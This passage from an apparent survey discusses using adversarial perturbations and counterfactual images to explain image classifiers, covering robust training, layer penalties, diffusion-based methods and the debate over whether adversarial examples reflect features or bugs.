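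With the small budget, Roberts and Tsiligkaridis examined a photograph of a mosque that their network had misclassified. The perturbation towards "mosque" added what looked like a minaret rising from the dome, which suggested to them that most mosques in the training photographs have minarets. For the sidewinder that the network classified as a horned viper, the perturbation towards "horned viper" made the spikes above the snake's eyes more pronounced. A clearer cable would have helped the network classify a suspension bridge correctly, and it seems to have treated the ships below the bridge as the supports of a pier. Each of these explanations is plausible for one photograph, and the one for the mosque could also be tested by counting minarets in the training data.

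No single perturbation budget is the right one, so showing several side by side gives a fuller account than picking the clearest picture. When Woods and colleagues increased the budget ρ from 0 to 0.2 for the same image, new features kept appearing instead of the existing ones just getting stronger. At small budgets, an adversarially trained network used a small dog-like shape around the nostrils in the original image. Networks that also had the gradient penalty reshaped the shading of the whole face.

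### From dense to sparse changes

Robust training makes the changes meaningful, but under an l2 or l-infinity bound they still cover the whole image. In *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space*, Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues (2022) agree that counterfactuals made by changing pixels need a robust network, but they object that earlier methods also made spurious changes to the background.

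A linear example shows why this happens. Suppose an object covers 10% of the pixels and each of its pixels has a weight of 3, while each background pixel has a weight of 1. The formula for the best perturbation under a p-norm bound then gives the share of the score gain that comes from the background:

| Bound | Gain from the background |
|---|---|
| l-infinity | 75% |
| l2 | 50% |
| p = 1.5 | 25% |
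| l1 | 0% |

Each background pixel matters only a third as much as an object pixel, but there are nine times as many background pixels. A sparser bound concentrates the budget on the pixels where each unit of change has the most effect, so the viewer sees a change to the object instead of a haze over the whole picture.

Boreiko and colleagues designed a bound with this aim and adapted the Frank–Wolfe method to optimise within it. They report subtle changes specific to the target class, and they used the results to find ImageNet classifiers that relied on irrelevant features in the training photographs. Roberts and Tsiligkaridis had introduced their sparse steps for a similar purpose a year earlier.

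The word "spurious" can be misleading, though. In the linear example, the background supplies half the gain under l2, so the l2 map correctly includes it. The sparse map is easier to read because it leaves out many small influences. A dense map is safer for finding unexpected evidence, as Roberts and Tsiligkaridis's two versions of the white shark suggested, but a sparse one is better for showing a person what separates two similar classes.

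Some of the same researchers later used diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, to make counterfactuals. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) cites several methods of this kind.

### How robust is robust enough?

Woods and colleagues compared explanations from CIFAR10 networks trained in different ways. The robustness measure in their table is based on the size of the change needed to reduce the correct class's probability to chance, and higher values are better.

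| Training | Accuracy on clean images | Robustness | Appearance of the explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.2% | 0.0014 | Static |
| Adversarial training only | 87.4% | 0.0153 | First signs of features, but "car" and "cat" look much alike |
| Gradient penalty only | 68.7% | 0.0423 | Clear features |
| Both | 68.4% | 0.0450 | Clear features |

The gradient penalty alone was enough to produce clear explanations, so adversarial training is not essential. However, the networks that produced these explanations made about four times as many errors as the standard network.

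A weaker version of the penalty made the network about three times as robust as the standard one without reducing accuracy. At a stronger setting, which lowered accuracy to 84.5%, many of the perturbations that fooled the network still looked like random noise. They began to look like deliberate changes to the object at a setting where accuracy was only 56.5%. Other improvements to the training later recovered some of the lost accuracy, so the exact trade-off isn't fixed. In these experiments, though, a network could become noticeably more robust without its perturbations becoming readable.

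Woods and colleagues judged readability mostly by eye. For one image, they chose the most convincing explanation for each of the ten classes, and seven of the ten came from the network with both kinds of training. They say that a study with other people would be worthwhile. Another part of their work gives a rough idea of how hard these judgements are. Two annotators looked at strongly perturbed images from a moderately robust network and decided whether each still showed its original class. They agreed on 68% of the 106 images that both saw.

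The claim that only robust models give readable perturbations is too strong. Park and colleagues produced perturbations resembling dogs, birds and mushrooms from a standard network by computing each one over many images. Akhtar and colleagues use similar results to argue that standard networks are closer to human perception than this view implies. However, they used a robust network to draw and edit images, and they acknowledge that a standard one would need a more sophisticated external mechanism for these tasks. A more defensible claim is that producing a readable perturbation from one image with plain PGD usually requires a robust network.

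### Which network does the map explain?

Most people who want an explanation already have a network, and it is usually a standard one because standard networks are more accurate. Training a robust network and reading its perturbations explains the new network rather than the one they have. On ImageNet, robust training reduced the accuracy of Woods and colleagues' network from 65.6% to 42.2%, and the robust network that Santurkar and colleagues used to make their pictures was only 45% accurate. A standard and a robust network whose accuracies differ this much must disagree on many photographs, so they can't be using the same evidence in the same way.

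In Tsipras and colleagues' theoretical example, each input belongs to class +1 or −1 and has one strong feature, which matches the class 95% of the time. It also has many weak features, each of which is random noise with a slight shift towards the class. With 10,000 weak features, a standard deviation of 1 and a shift of 0.04, a single weak feature indicates the right class only 51.6% of the time, while the average of all 10,000 is right more than 99.9% of the time.

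An l-infinity attacker with a budget of 0.08 can reverse the shift in every weak feature, and the average is then almost always wrong. The strong feature is +1 or −1, so a change of 0.08 hardly affects it. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with 99% accuracy on this data has at most 19% accuracy under such an attack. Adversarial training gives a classifier that is right 95% of the time with or without the attack, because it relies on the strong feature.

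A perturbation map of the robust classifier would show the strong feature and little else. In the most accurate standard classifier, that feature adds only about 2.9 to the log-odds of the right class when it is correct, while the weak features together add about 32 on average. The map would be clear and accurate for the robust classifier, but it would leave out more than 90% of the evidence that the standard classifier uses.

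Real images may not be like this example, but Tsipras and colleagues found a milder version of the pattern in linear classifiers for handwritten digits. The standard classifier gave some weight to pixels only weakly related to the class, while the robust one gave them none. They also found that adversarial training can improve accuracy when there is little training data but starts to reduce it as the data grows. The gap between standard and robust networks may therefore be largest for the well-trained networks that people most want to explain.

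According to the survey *A.I. Robustness* (2022), several other studies found a significant trade-off between robustness and accuracy, and some found that adversarial training affects some classes more than others. A map for a badly affected class would describe a network that is especially poor at recognising that class.

Defenders of robust explanations can reply that people should use the robust network, so that the map explains the network that makes the decisions. This fully answers the objection, and it may be worthwhile where attacks are a real danger. Woods and colleagues' most robust CIFAR10 network was more accurate than the one with adversarial training alone once attacks reached an RMS change of about 0.01, which is virtually invisible. In most other settings, particularly in medicine, giving up more than 20 percentage points of accuracy for better explanations would be hard to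 justify.

*MAGIC* (2022) uses a "quasi-robust" classifier, trained with a low perturbation bound, as a compromise. The classifier is accurate enough for ordinary use and can generate images. This is promising, but the method uses masks to guide generation, so its images don't show that plain perturbations of such a network would be readable. Woods and colleagues' experience with weak penalties suggests that such perturbations might not be.

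The best reply is a more modest one, that a map from the robust network can suggest what to look for in the standard one because both learn from the same photographs. Roberts and Tsiligkaridis's robust network produced something like a diving cage for "white shark". Woods and colleagues targeted the same class and found that their networks mostly added water, and they point out that many shark photographs in ImageNet are mainly water. These different pictures both point to the shark's surroundings, and anyone can check this on a standard network by replacing the water in real photographs and measuring how far the shark score falls. If it falls, the evidence about the standard network comes from the edited photographs, and the robust network's map only suggested the test.

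These accuracy figures come from networks of 2018 and 2019, mostly small by current standards, so the accuracy lost to robust training may differ for the networks people use now. A smaller loss would weaken the practical objection. But two networks can be equally accurate and still rely on different features, so an analyst would have to repeat the check on the standard network even if robust training didn't reduce accuracy.

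## The view that a pixel bound is not enough

Robust training changes the network that an analyst wants to explain. Other researchers keep the network as it is and change the set of images that the attack may produce. They think the perturbations of standard networks look like noise because a limit on pixel changes is the wrong limit.

Distance in pixel values is a poor guide to meaning. On a 224-by-224 colour image with values from 0 to 1, an l2 budget of 12 allows a faint haze that changes every value by 0.03. This haze may exploit the network without showing a feature of any object. The same budget is almost enough to turn a black square of 7 by 7 pixels white. Moving the whole photograph one pixel to the left will often exceed it, though nobody would notice the shift. Researchers who consider a pixel bound insufficient want to define the allowed set by perception, or by a model of what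 natural images look like.

### Limiting changes inside the network

*Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball* (Elliott, Law and Russell, 2019) starts from the philosopher David Lewis's account of counterfactuals, in which one looks for the most similar possible world where the outcome is different. If any grid of pixel values counts as a possible world, and similarity means a small l2 distance, this search produces an ordinary adversarial perturbation.

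They consider two reasons why such perturbations are invisible and miss the object. One is Goodfellow's argument that a very large number of tiny changes add up. The other is that some changes grow as they pass through the network. If each layer multiplied a change by 1.5, it would be about 5 times as large after four layers and about 650 times as large after sixteen. Most changes don't grow like this, but an attack searches for the ones that do.

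Elliott and colleagues therefore penalise changes in the network's intermediate layers as well as in the pixels. They look for the image x′ that minimises

(M(x′) − T)² + λ′ Σₗ ‖Cˡ(x′) − Cˡ(x)‖² + λ ‖x′ − x‖².

M is the score of the original class minus the highest other score, so it becomes negative when the prediction changes, and T is a target below zero (−2 in most of the paper's tests). Cˡ is the output of layer l, and the sum covers the layers chosen for restriction. For suitable values of λ′ and λ, this amounts to limiting both distances, hence the "perceptual ball" in the title. The penalties avoid exact projection onto this set, which would be difficult because each value in a layer depends on many pixels, so clipping the pixels one by one no longer works.

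A change that grows as it passes through the network is now penalized heavily, even if it is tiny in the pixels. Suppose pixel A has three times the weight of pixel B, but changing A disturbs the intermediate layers much more, so that its total penalty is 30 per squared unit against 2 for B. In a linear approximation where the two pixels affect separate parts of each layer, the best change to each pixel is proportional to its weight divided by its penalty. B therefore changes five times as much as A, whereas with a penalty on pixels alone, A would change three times as much as B.

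This helps remove noise, but it also changes what the map means. The network really is more sensitive to pixel A, and the new map doesn't show that. Instead, the map shows how to change the prediction while disturbing the rest of the network's processing as little as possible. Such a change may well be closer to how ordinary photographs differ from each other.

### Does the layer penalty help?

As Elliott and colleagues restricted more layers of VGG-19, including higher ones, the perturbation became more compact and more concentrated on the object. In a photograph of a butterfly among flowers, it was concentrated on the butterfly. It also tended to cover the textured inside of an object, such as the knit of a pair of socks, whereas other gradient methods mark the edges. Elliott and colleagues connect this with the known tendency of ImageNet networks to rely on texture.

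To compare their method with others, they turned each perturbation into a saliency map by averaging the squared changes over the colour channels and blurring the result. They then ran three standard tests. In the localisation test, a box drawn around the highlighted area must overlap enough with the labelled object. The deletion and insertion tests work much as they did for AGI, except that deleted pixels turn grey and insertion starts from a blurred photograph. In the pointing game, the most salient point must fall on the object.

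| Test | Pixel penalty only | Pixel and layer penalties | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Localisation error (lower is better) | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Deletion, no blur (lower is better) | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Insertion, slight blur (higher is better) | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Pointing game (higher is better) | 81.2% | 85.1% | 88.0% |

The layer penalty improved every result. Multiplying the map by the gradient reduced the localisation error further, to 0.41. But the improvement in localisation is modest, and the 2,000 test images seem to include the 1,000 that Elliott and colleagues used to choose the layers. The perturbation with only a pixel penalty also did slightly better than Grad-CAM, which had an error of 0.48. A pixel limit evidently has some use for locating an object, as long as the result is blurred.

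No single map achieved all of these scores. Without blur, the layer-penalised maps had the best deletion score but an insertion score of only 0.54. The best choice of layers also varied. For the pointing game, restricting one high layer worked better than restricting a long run of them.

A map scores well on the localisation and pointing tests if it marks the labelled object, whether or not the network uses that object. Elliott and colleagues list as failures a tricycle whose map marked the children beside it and a mountain whose map marked the people in front. If the network had learned to expect children near tricycles, the tricycle map was accurate and should not have counted as a failure. The deletion test is better evidence about the network, and the layer penalty clearly improved results on it. Elliott and colleagues also randomised the network's layers one by one, starting from the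 output. The highlighting spread to other objects and textures and eventually almost disappeared, so the maps depend on what the network has learned.

The perturbations remained invisible. Elliott and colleagues think their penalty keeps changes from growing through the layers but can't stop many small changes from adding up. The method therefore gives a better map of where to look, but seeing a changed feature requires a stronger constraint.

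### Allowing only evidence that was already there

A stricter rule inside the network comes from Wagner, Köhler and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*. Their method, FGVis, looks for the parts of a photograph that are enough to produce a given class. It multiplies the image x by a mask m, which has a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel and colour channel, and minimises

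φ(m · x) + λ × (the sum of the mask values),

where φ is small when the masked image still gets a high score for the class. Pixels with a mask value of 0 turn grey. The mask can start full and lose irrelevant pixels, or start empty and gain relevant ones.

Masks have the same weakness as attacks. Cutting pixels out of a photograph creates new edges and speckles, and the optimiser can arrange these artefacts so that they alone make the classifier predict a class. Wagner and colleagues call this adversarial evidence. Earlier methods avoided it with coarse or smooth masks, which can't show fine detail.

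FGVis instead restricts the neurons, using a rule with no settings to tune. If a neuron had an activation of 0.8 for the original photograph, its activation for the masked one must lie between 0 and 0.8, and if it was 0, it must stay at 0. Each neuron therefore has an interval, much like the one PGD gives each pixel value, but the program can't clip activations independently because the pixels determine them all together. Instead, it filters the gradients during backpropagation, removing those that would push a neuron's activation beyond its limit.

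Wagner and colleagues tested the rule on a photograph of an agama, a kind of lizard. Without the rule, a mask that started empty could make VGG-16 classify the photograph as a limousine. With the rule, the program could no longer produce a mask that did this, but it could still produce one that explained "agama".

A neuron's activation represents a feature at a particular location, so the rule allows only features that the network detected in the original image. It can still give misleading results. Suppose a faint wheel-like pattern adds 0.1 to the limousine score and the lizard's scales subtract 0.8. Masking the scales raises the total from −0.7 to 0.1 without activating anything new. This kind of masking wasn't enough to produce a limousine from the agama, but it could matter for two similar classes.

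The rule also excludes most of the explanations that Woods and colleagues got from their robust network. A hole in the sandwich's bun or legs for a horse would require neurons to detect something that wasn't in the photograph. FGVis is therefore suited to explaining the prediction a network made, but it can't show what the image would need to contain for the network to make a different one.

### Attacking through a diffusion model

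To draw new features without a robust network, the attack needs some information about what images look like. In 2019, Elliott and colleagues judged that image generators were good enough for small datasets of digits but not for ImageNet photographs. Diffusion models have since made generators much more practical for such photographs.

Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023), in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, put a diffusion model between the attack and the classifier. Their method is called ACE. Each iteration has four parts:

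1. The program adds random noise to the current image.
2. The diffusion model removes the noise in a few steps, which gives a cleaned image F(x′).
3. The classifier processes the cleaned image, and the program computes the loss for the target class.
4. Backpropagation carries the gradient through the classifier and the diffusion steps to the pixels, and PGD changes them.

The attack minimises L(F(x′), y′) + λ d(x′, x), where y′ is the target class and d is an l1 or l2 distance. The noisy image is √ᾱ · x′ + √(1 − ᾱ) · ε, where ε here is random noise and ᾱ falls as the noise increases. If ᾱ were 0.9, the noise would have a standard deviation of about 0.32 on the scale from −1 to 1 that these models usually use. An l-infinity budget of 8/255 is only 0.06 on that scale. The diffusion model tends to remove a faint adversarial pattern along with the noise, so the attack makes progress mainly through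 changes that survive denoising, such as a different mouth.

Jeanneret and colleagues run PGD for 50 steps without any bound, so there is no projection. The diffusion model and the distance penalty constrain the perturbation instead. Plain gradient descent also worked in place of the sign steps, but it needed twice as many iterations.

The cleaning can change things unrelated to the class. When the target was a smile, it sometimes changed the hair. ACE therefore marks the areas where the new image differs most from the original, widens them a little and restores everything else, using the diffusion model again to blend the two parts.

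On photographs of celebrities, ACE changed the "smile" prediction of a standard network in 99.9% of cases. Its images had a Fréchet Inception Distance (lower is better) of 1.27, against 3.17 for DiME, an earlier method that steers the diffusion model's generation directly. Jeanneret and colleagues point out that this measure gives better scores to images whose pixels are mostly untouched. When they compared the changed images only with photographs that hadn't been used to make them, ACE's lead shrank, with 3.97 against DiME's 4.89.

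ImageNet was harder. Only 47% of attempts to change zebras into sorrels (brown horses) or sorrels into zebras succeeded with the l1 distance, and 81% with l2. Some changes from zebra to sorrel added a stable-like background as well as brown fur, while adding stripes was enough to turn a sorrel into a zebra.

One test by Jeanneret and colleagues suggests that the attack can also exploit the diffusion model. The attack used a shortened denoising process to save computation. When they cleaned the finished "smile" images with the full process, the share with the target prediction fell from 99.8% to 93.4%. They had expected this drop, but it means that some of the changes depended on the shortened process.

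Other diffusion methods also use a robust network. *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues, 2022) can explain any ImageNet classifier, but it uses a separate robust model to steer the process away from meaningless changes. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (Luu, Le and colleagues, 2025) avoids the robust model by using a saliency method to find the region to change and discarding part of the adversarial gradient.

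### A path through robust features

*Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that a good image generator doesn't prevent adversarial changes by itself. A generator turns a short list of numbers, called a latent code, into an image. Small changes to the code can still produce images that look natural and get the target label without showing the target class. Zaher and colleagues found many such cases when they measured distance in pixels or in the features of a standard classifier. The same problem may also affect the perceptual ball, because it relies on the layers of the same standard network that the attack is trying to fool.

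They measure distance in the features of a robust network instead. The classifier they explain is a separate, standard network. Their method looks for a geodesic, the shortest path under a given measure of distance, through a series of generated images. With about ten latent codes zᵢ along the path, it minimises

E = ½ Σᵢ Σₖ (wₖ / δt) × ‖hₖ(g(zᵢ₊₁)) − hₖ(g(zᵢ))‖²,

where g(zᵢ) is the i-th image, hₖ is the output of layer k of the robust network, wₖ adjusts for the size of that layer and δt is one divided by the number of steps. Squaring the differences favours gradual change. Ten steps of 0.1 have squares that add up to 0.1, while a single jump of 1 contributes 1.

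To turn a cat into a dog, the program first encodes the cat photograph and a real dog photograph. Over 200 steps, it finds a smooth path between the two encodings with both ends fixed. During the next 300 steps, it also moves the dog end and adds the classifier's loss for "dog" to the objective. After every 50 of these steps, it multiplies the weight of that loss by five and cuts the path back to the point nearest the cat that the classifier already labels as a dog. The final endpoint is the counterfactual, which usually has a dog's muzzle and ears and keeps the cat's pose and background.

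The older methods in the main comparison used the same generator and changed the prediction for 92% to 98% of animal images, about as often as the new one (95%). To check whether the results had moved towards the target class, Zaher and colleagues compared each result with training images in the features of another robust network. Their "semantic margin", which should be positive, is the average distance to the 16 nearest images of other classes minus the average distance to the 16 nearest images of the target class. It was 0.74 for the new method and between −0.48 and 0.05 for the others. The 0.74 figure is doubtful because another table gives 0.42 for what seems to be the same setup, but 0.42 is still well above the rest.

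### Standard and robust classifiers compared

Zaher and colleagues also tested whether a robust classifier would make their special distance unnecessary. They ran plain gradient descent on the latent code, using only the classification loss, with both a standard and a robust ResNet-50. They compared these results with those of their geodesic method on the standard network.

They report five measures. They use the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) to compare the counterfactuals with real images of the target class, and LPIPS to compare each original with its counterfactual. R-FID and R-LPIPS are the same measures computed with robust networks, which are harder to fool. Lower is better for all four. The fifth measure, the alignment score, is based on the change in robust features from the original to its counterfactual. It is the share of that change's squared length that lies along directions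 the generator can produce by small changes to the original's code. It ranges from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Method and classifier | FID | R-FID | LPIPS | R-LPIPS | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, standard | 25.4 | 39.7 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.17 |
| Gradient descent, robust | 13.2 | 16.6 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.74 |
| Geodesic, standard | 8.5 | 9.4 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.89 |

Switching to the robust classifier, with the same generator and search, removed more than half of the perceived difference. This supports the view that robust training makes perturbations more meaningful. The geodesic method did even better without a robust classifier, although some of the pictures made with the robust network already looked like plausible dogs.

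Three of the measures use robust features, which favours the geodesic method because it optimises distance in such features. It also came first on the two ordinary measures, so the choice of measures doesn't fully explain its advantage. The table has no row for the geodesic method on the robust classifier. If the results there were similar to those in the last row, the generator and the robust features would seem to influence the pictures more than the classifier does.

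Zaher and colleagues acknowledge that the robust network used for the distance measure is reliable only near images like those it was trained on. No ordinary photograph closely resembles a picture halfway between a cat and a dog, so the measure may be least reliable in the middle of the path.

### The classifier or the generator?

Any outside knowledge used to make the picture more natural can also add something the classifier doesn't use. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) objects that, with generative methods in general, it can be hard to tell whether a picture reflects the classifier's decision boundary, what the generator has learned about images, or artefacts of the optimisation. *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2023), which proposes such a method, concedes that social biases in a large diffusion model may appear in the explanations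 and mislead people.

Suppose a smile detector responds only to raised cheeks. In photographs, raised cheeks nearly always come with a smiling mouth, and a diffusion model learns this. When the attack raises the cheeks, the model may add the mouth, and the viewer will conclude that the detector responds to mouths. Jeanneret and colleagues count it as a strength that their diffusion model captures the dependencies between facial attributes. This makes the faces more realistic, but it can also hide the fault an analyst is looking for.

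He and Gori (2026), in *Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis*, go further and make counterfactuals without a classifier. They separate what two sets of medical images have in common from what is particular to each, and swap only the particular part, which turns an image of a healthy person into one of a patient. They do this to avoid the biases of classifiers, but someone trying to explain a classifier wants to see those biases. The method's success also shows that a convincing change of class need not reveal anything about a network's decisions.

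The geodesic method seems especially open to the objection because its search starts with a path that ends at a photograph of a real dog, so the dog's features are present before the classifier's loss has any influence. Zaher and colleagues repeated the search with 15 different target photographs for each image. For cats turned into dogs, the results differed only about a fifth as much as random dog pictures do. The choice of dog therefore matters little, but all 15 searches used the same generator and robust network, which could have introduced the same features into every result.

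The classifier does have some influence. When Zaher and colleagues held the weight of its loss at 0.0001, 37% of the endpoints kept the target class, compared with 95% when the weight increased. The classifier may mainly determine how far along the path the picture stops, while the generator and the robust network determine what changes on the way.

Supporters of these methods have some good replies. Zaher and colleagues keep the classifier separate from the networks that supply the images and the distance, and the older methods' poor results show that a strong generator doesn't automatically produce a convincing dog. Jeanneret and colleagues use the diffusion model mainly as a filter, adding little enough noise to preserve the photograph's structure. On street scenes, which the network classified as calling for driving on or slowing down, ACE put traffic-light colours onto buildings. Learning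 from natural images wouldn't lead a model to put them there, so the colours probably reflect what the classifier responds to.

Jeanneret and colleagues' best reply uses real photographs. ACE's images suggested that the age classifier associated frowning with being old, so they photographed a person with and without a frown in the same surroundings. With the frown, the prediction changed from young to old. The images also suggested that the smile classifier relied on high cheekbones and red cheeks. It classified an unsmiling person with high cheekbones as smiling, and red make-up on the cheeks raised its confidence. These tests are very small, and they test hypotheses chosen after looking through ACE's images, but the diffusion model can't have supplied the frown or the make-up.

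### Changing the classifier and keeping everything else

The most direct way to separate the two sources is to change only the classifier and keep the photograph, the generator and all the settings the same. *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) describes such an experiment with a robust network, several standard ones and a random one. The standard networks guided the diffusion process successfully, but the results were adversarial examples that other networks, used as judges, didn't assign to the target class. Only the robust network genuinely changed the class. Its images also differed more from the originals, with an LPIPS distance of 0.38 against 0.29 to 0.32 for the others, so the generator clearly wasn't producing the same image for every classifier.

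That experiment doesn't show which visible features came from which source. To find out, one could train two classifiers on the same classes and give one a known shortcut, such as a small blue mark added to most of the dog photographs in its training set. The generator would have to be trained on photographs with and without the mark, since otherwise it couldn't produce the mark. If the mark appeared only in the counterfactuals for the classifier with the shortcut, it would have come from that classifier. A muzzle that looked the same in both sets would remain ambiguous, since both classifiers might use it or the generator might add it to every dog. To resolve this, one could train a third classifier that used only the mark. If its counterfactuals also gained a muzzle, the muzzle must have come from the generator or the robust features.

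Zaher and colleagues present plausible counterfactuals for two standard networks, a ResNet-18 and a DenseNet-121, as evidence that the method works with any classifier. Without a known difference between the two, we can't tell from similar pictures whether the networks rely on the same features.

Keeping the classifier and changing the generator is a weaker test. Zaher and colleagues got similar distances with two versions of the StyleGAN generator, but generators trained on the same photographs will have learned the same associations between cheeks and mouths. A more useful test would be to copy only the cheeks or only the mouth from a finished counterfactual into the original photograph and measure the classifier's response to each.

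## Where the class patterns in perturbations come from

Plain PGD uses no image generator, so a muzzle in its map must come from the starting photograph or through the classifier. The classifier may have learned from its training data that muzzles predict dogs. But a perturbation can also exploit a fault that only one network has, and robust training may make gradients look orderly regardless of what the network has learned. A single map can reflect all of these influences.

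### Training on the wrong labels

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, tested whether perturbations contain information about the target class by training a new network on them. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is above zero. It is robust if it stays useful under the worst allowed perturbation of every image:

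average of [ min over allowed δ of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0.

A useful feature that fails this condition is non-robust. It helps to classify ordinary photographs, but a small perturbation can make it indicate the wrong class. The definition doesn't depend on whether people can see the feature.

The experiment on CIFAR10 had six steps:

1. They trained a standard ResNet-50 on ordinary photographs.
2. They chose a target class for each training photograph, either at random or by a fixed rule that moves every class to the next one on the list. Under the fixed rule, every cat gets the target "deer" and every dog gets "frog".
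3. They ran 100 steps of targeted PGD on the network with an l2 budget of 0.5, or about 0.9% of the brightness range per pixel value.
4. They labelled each perturbed photograph with its target class. A person would still see a cat and think the label "deer" was a mistake.
5. They trained a new network from scratch on these photographs and labels only.
6. They tested it on ordinary photographs with the correct labels.

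They repeated this on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of the ImageNet classes into nine broad ones.

| Training images | Accuracy, CIFAR10 | Accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed photographs, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed photographs, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR10. The ImageNet figures are harder to interpret because 118 of the 203 original classes are dogs. If the test set keeps those proportions, a network could score 58% by recognising dogs alone.

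The fixed-target result is more surprising. Every cat in the training set had the label "deer", yet the new network gave the correct label to 43.7% of the test photographs and the shifted label to only 16.2%. A network that learned from the visible animals would call test cats deer and get almost everything wrong.

Wrong labels alone don't produce the effect. When Ilyas and his co-authors computed the perturbations on a robust network instead, the result reversed, and the new network gave 5.8% of images the correct label and 65.5% the shifted one. Perturbations this small usually can't change a robust network's prediction, so they contained little evidence for the target class, and the new network learned from the visible animals.

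### Random and fixed targets

The higher accuracy with random targets is weaker evidence for non-robust features. Goh (2019) pointed out in *Robust Feature Leakage* that the attack could also leave faint traces of robust features in the images, which a new network could learn from.

Suppose a robust feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, a non-robust feature is +0.05 for cats and −0.05 for dogs, and the attack can shift either feature by 0.1 towards the target. The table shows the average product of each feature and the new label. If this average is positive, the new network learns to use the feature in the right direction.

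| | Random target | Opposite class as target |
|---|---|---|
| Robust feature | +0.10 | −0.90 |
| Non-robust feature | +0.10 | +0.05 |

With random targets, both features become slightly informative. With fixed targets, the robust feature strongly indicates the wrong class, and the network can learn something correct only from the non-robust feature.

To measure the leak, Goh trained a linear classifier that could use only ten robust features. It reached 23.5% accuracy on ordinary CIFAR10 photographs after training on the random-target images, and 6.8% after training on the fixed-target ones. Goh compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, but that seems to be the Restricted ImageNet result, and the CIFAR10 total is 63.3%. So the leak could explain more of the random-target result than Goh's comparison suggests. It doesn't explain the fixed-target result, and Ilyas and colleagues replied that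 they had designed the fixed targets partly to rule out the leak.

The philosophical paper *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) concludes that the perturbations contain features that really do predict the class but that people can't recognise. It also describes an experiment in which people guessed the labels a computer would give to adversarial images. They did well above chance on most of the images, so some of these features may be faintly visible.

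### Why a new network can learn from perturbations

A linear model shows how faint perturbations can outweigh the photographs that contain them. Suppose a model with weights w separates two classes, and t = ±1 is the target. The best l2 perturbation is δ = εt w/‖w‖. Let a new model learn in the simplest possible way, by averaging each training image multiplied by its label. With random targets, its weights are

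average of t(x + δ) = average of t · x + ε w/‖w‖.

The first term shrinks as the number of photographs grows, because the labels are unrelated to the photographs. The second term is the same for every photograph, so it doesn't shrink.

CIFAR10 has 50,000 training photographs of 3,072 values each. If the values typically differ from the average image by 0.25, each photograph minus that average has a length of about 14, which is 28 times the length of the perturbation. When all the photographs are averaged, their contribution shrinks to about 0.06, while the contribution of the perturbation stays at 0.5. The new model therefore has nearly the same weights as the old one, although each perturbation was almost invisible.

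Deep networks don't learn by simple averaging, but the example also shows a limit of the relabelling experiment. Suppose the old model's weights combine a part of length 3, along which real photographs of the two classes differ, with a part of length 4, along which photographs hardly vary at all. Only 36% of the perturbation's squared length then comes from the useful part. The new model copies both parts, but the useless one hardly affects its output on ordinary photographs, so it is as accurate as the old model. A successful relabelling experiment therefore shows that the perturbations contain some learned features, but not that these features make up most of what a viewer sees in the map.

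The features do not seem to be specific to one architecture. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the fixed-target images made with the ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from these images were also the ones that the ResNet-50's perturbations fooled most often. Shared features would explain both results. Goodfellow and colleagues had attributed the transfer of perturbations between networks to the networks' linear behaviour. The two explanations are compatible, because nearly linear networks that learn the same task from similar data may well end up with similar weights.

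### Perturbations that fool only one network

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built perturbations that exploit the faults of a single network. He attacked a ResNet-18, f, while using ten other ResNet-18s, f₁ to f₁₀, as a check. Each step pushed f towards the target class and pushed the other ten towards the original class:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ − α[ ∇ₓL(f, xᵗ, target) + average of ∇ₓL(fᵢ, xᵗ, original class) ] ).

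Nakkiran used the usual projection, then measured how often the perturbations made a newly trained network predict the same wrong class, and repeated the relabelling experiment with fixed targets.

| Perturbation | Fools f | Fools a new network | Relabelling: correct labels | Relabelling: shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, l-infinity | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, l-infinity | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
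| PGD, l2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, l2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

His perturbations fooled f almost every time but hardly affected other networks, and a network trained on them learned the shifted labels. A map of such a perturbation would depend on the network without showing anything that predicts the class. Ilyas and his co-authors accepted this result and replied that they had never claimed all perturbations come from useful features. They added that the failure to transfer supports the link they drew between transfer and shared features.

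The relabelling part of Nakkiran's test is less clear than the table suggests. His extra term strengthens the original class in each image, and with fixed targets the original class perfectly predicts the new label, so the new network would learn the shifted labels even if the perturbation still contained some evidence for the target class. Random targets would remove this problem because the original class would no longer predict the label.

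Nakkiran agrees that ordinary PGD finds useful features, but his l-infinity results are a reason for caution about maps made under that bound. After training on ordinary l-infinity perturbations, the new network gave more shifted labels than correct ones. The perturbations weren't too small, since a budget of 8/255 allows an l2 length of up to 1.74, more than three times the budget Ilyas and his co-authors used. They still contained some information about the target class. The network gave the correct label 23.7% of the time, compared with the 6.6% expected if it had spread its answers other than the shifted label evenly over the other nine classes.

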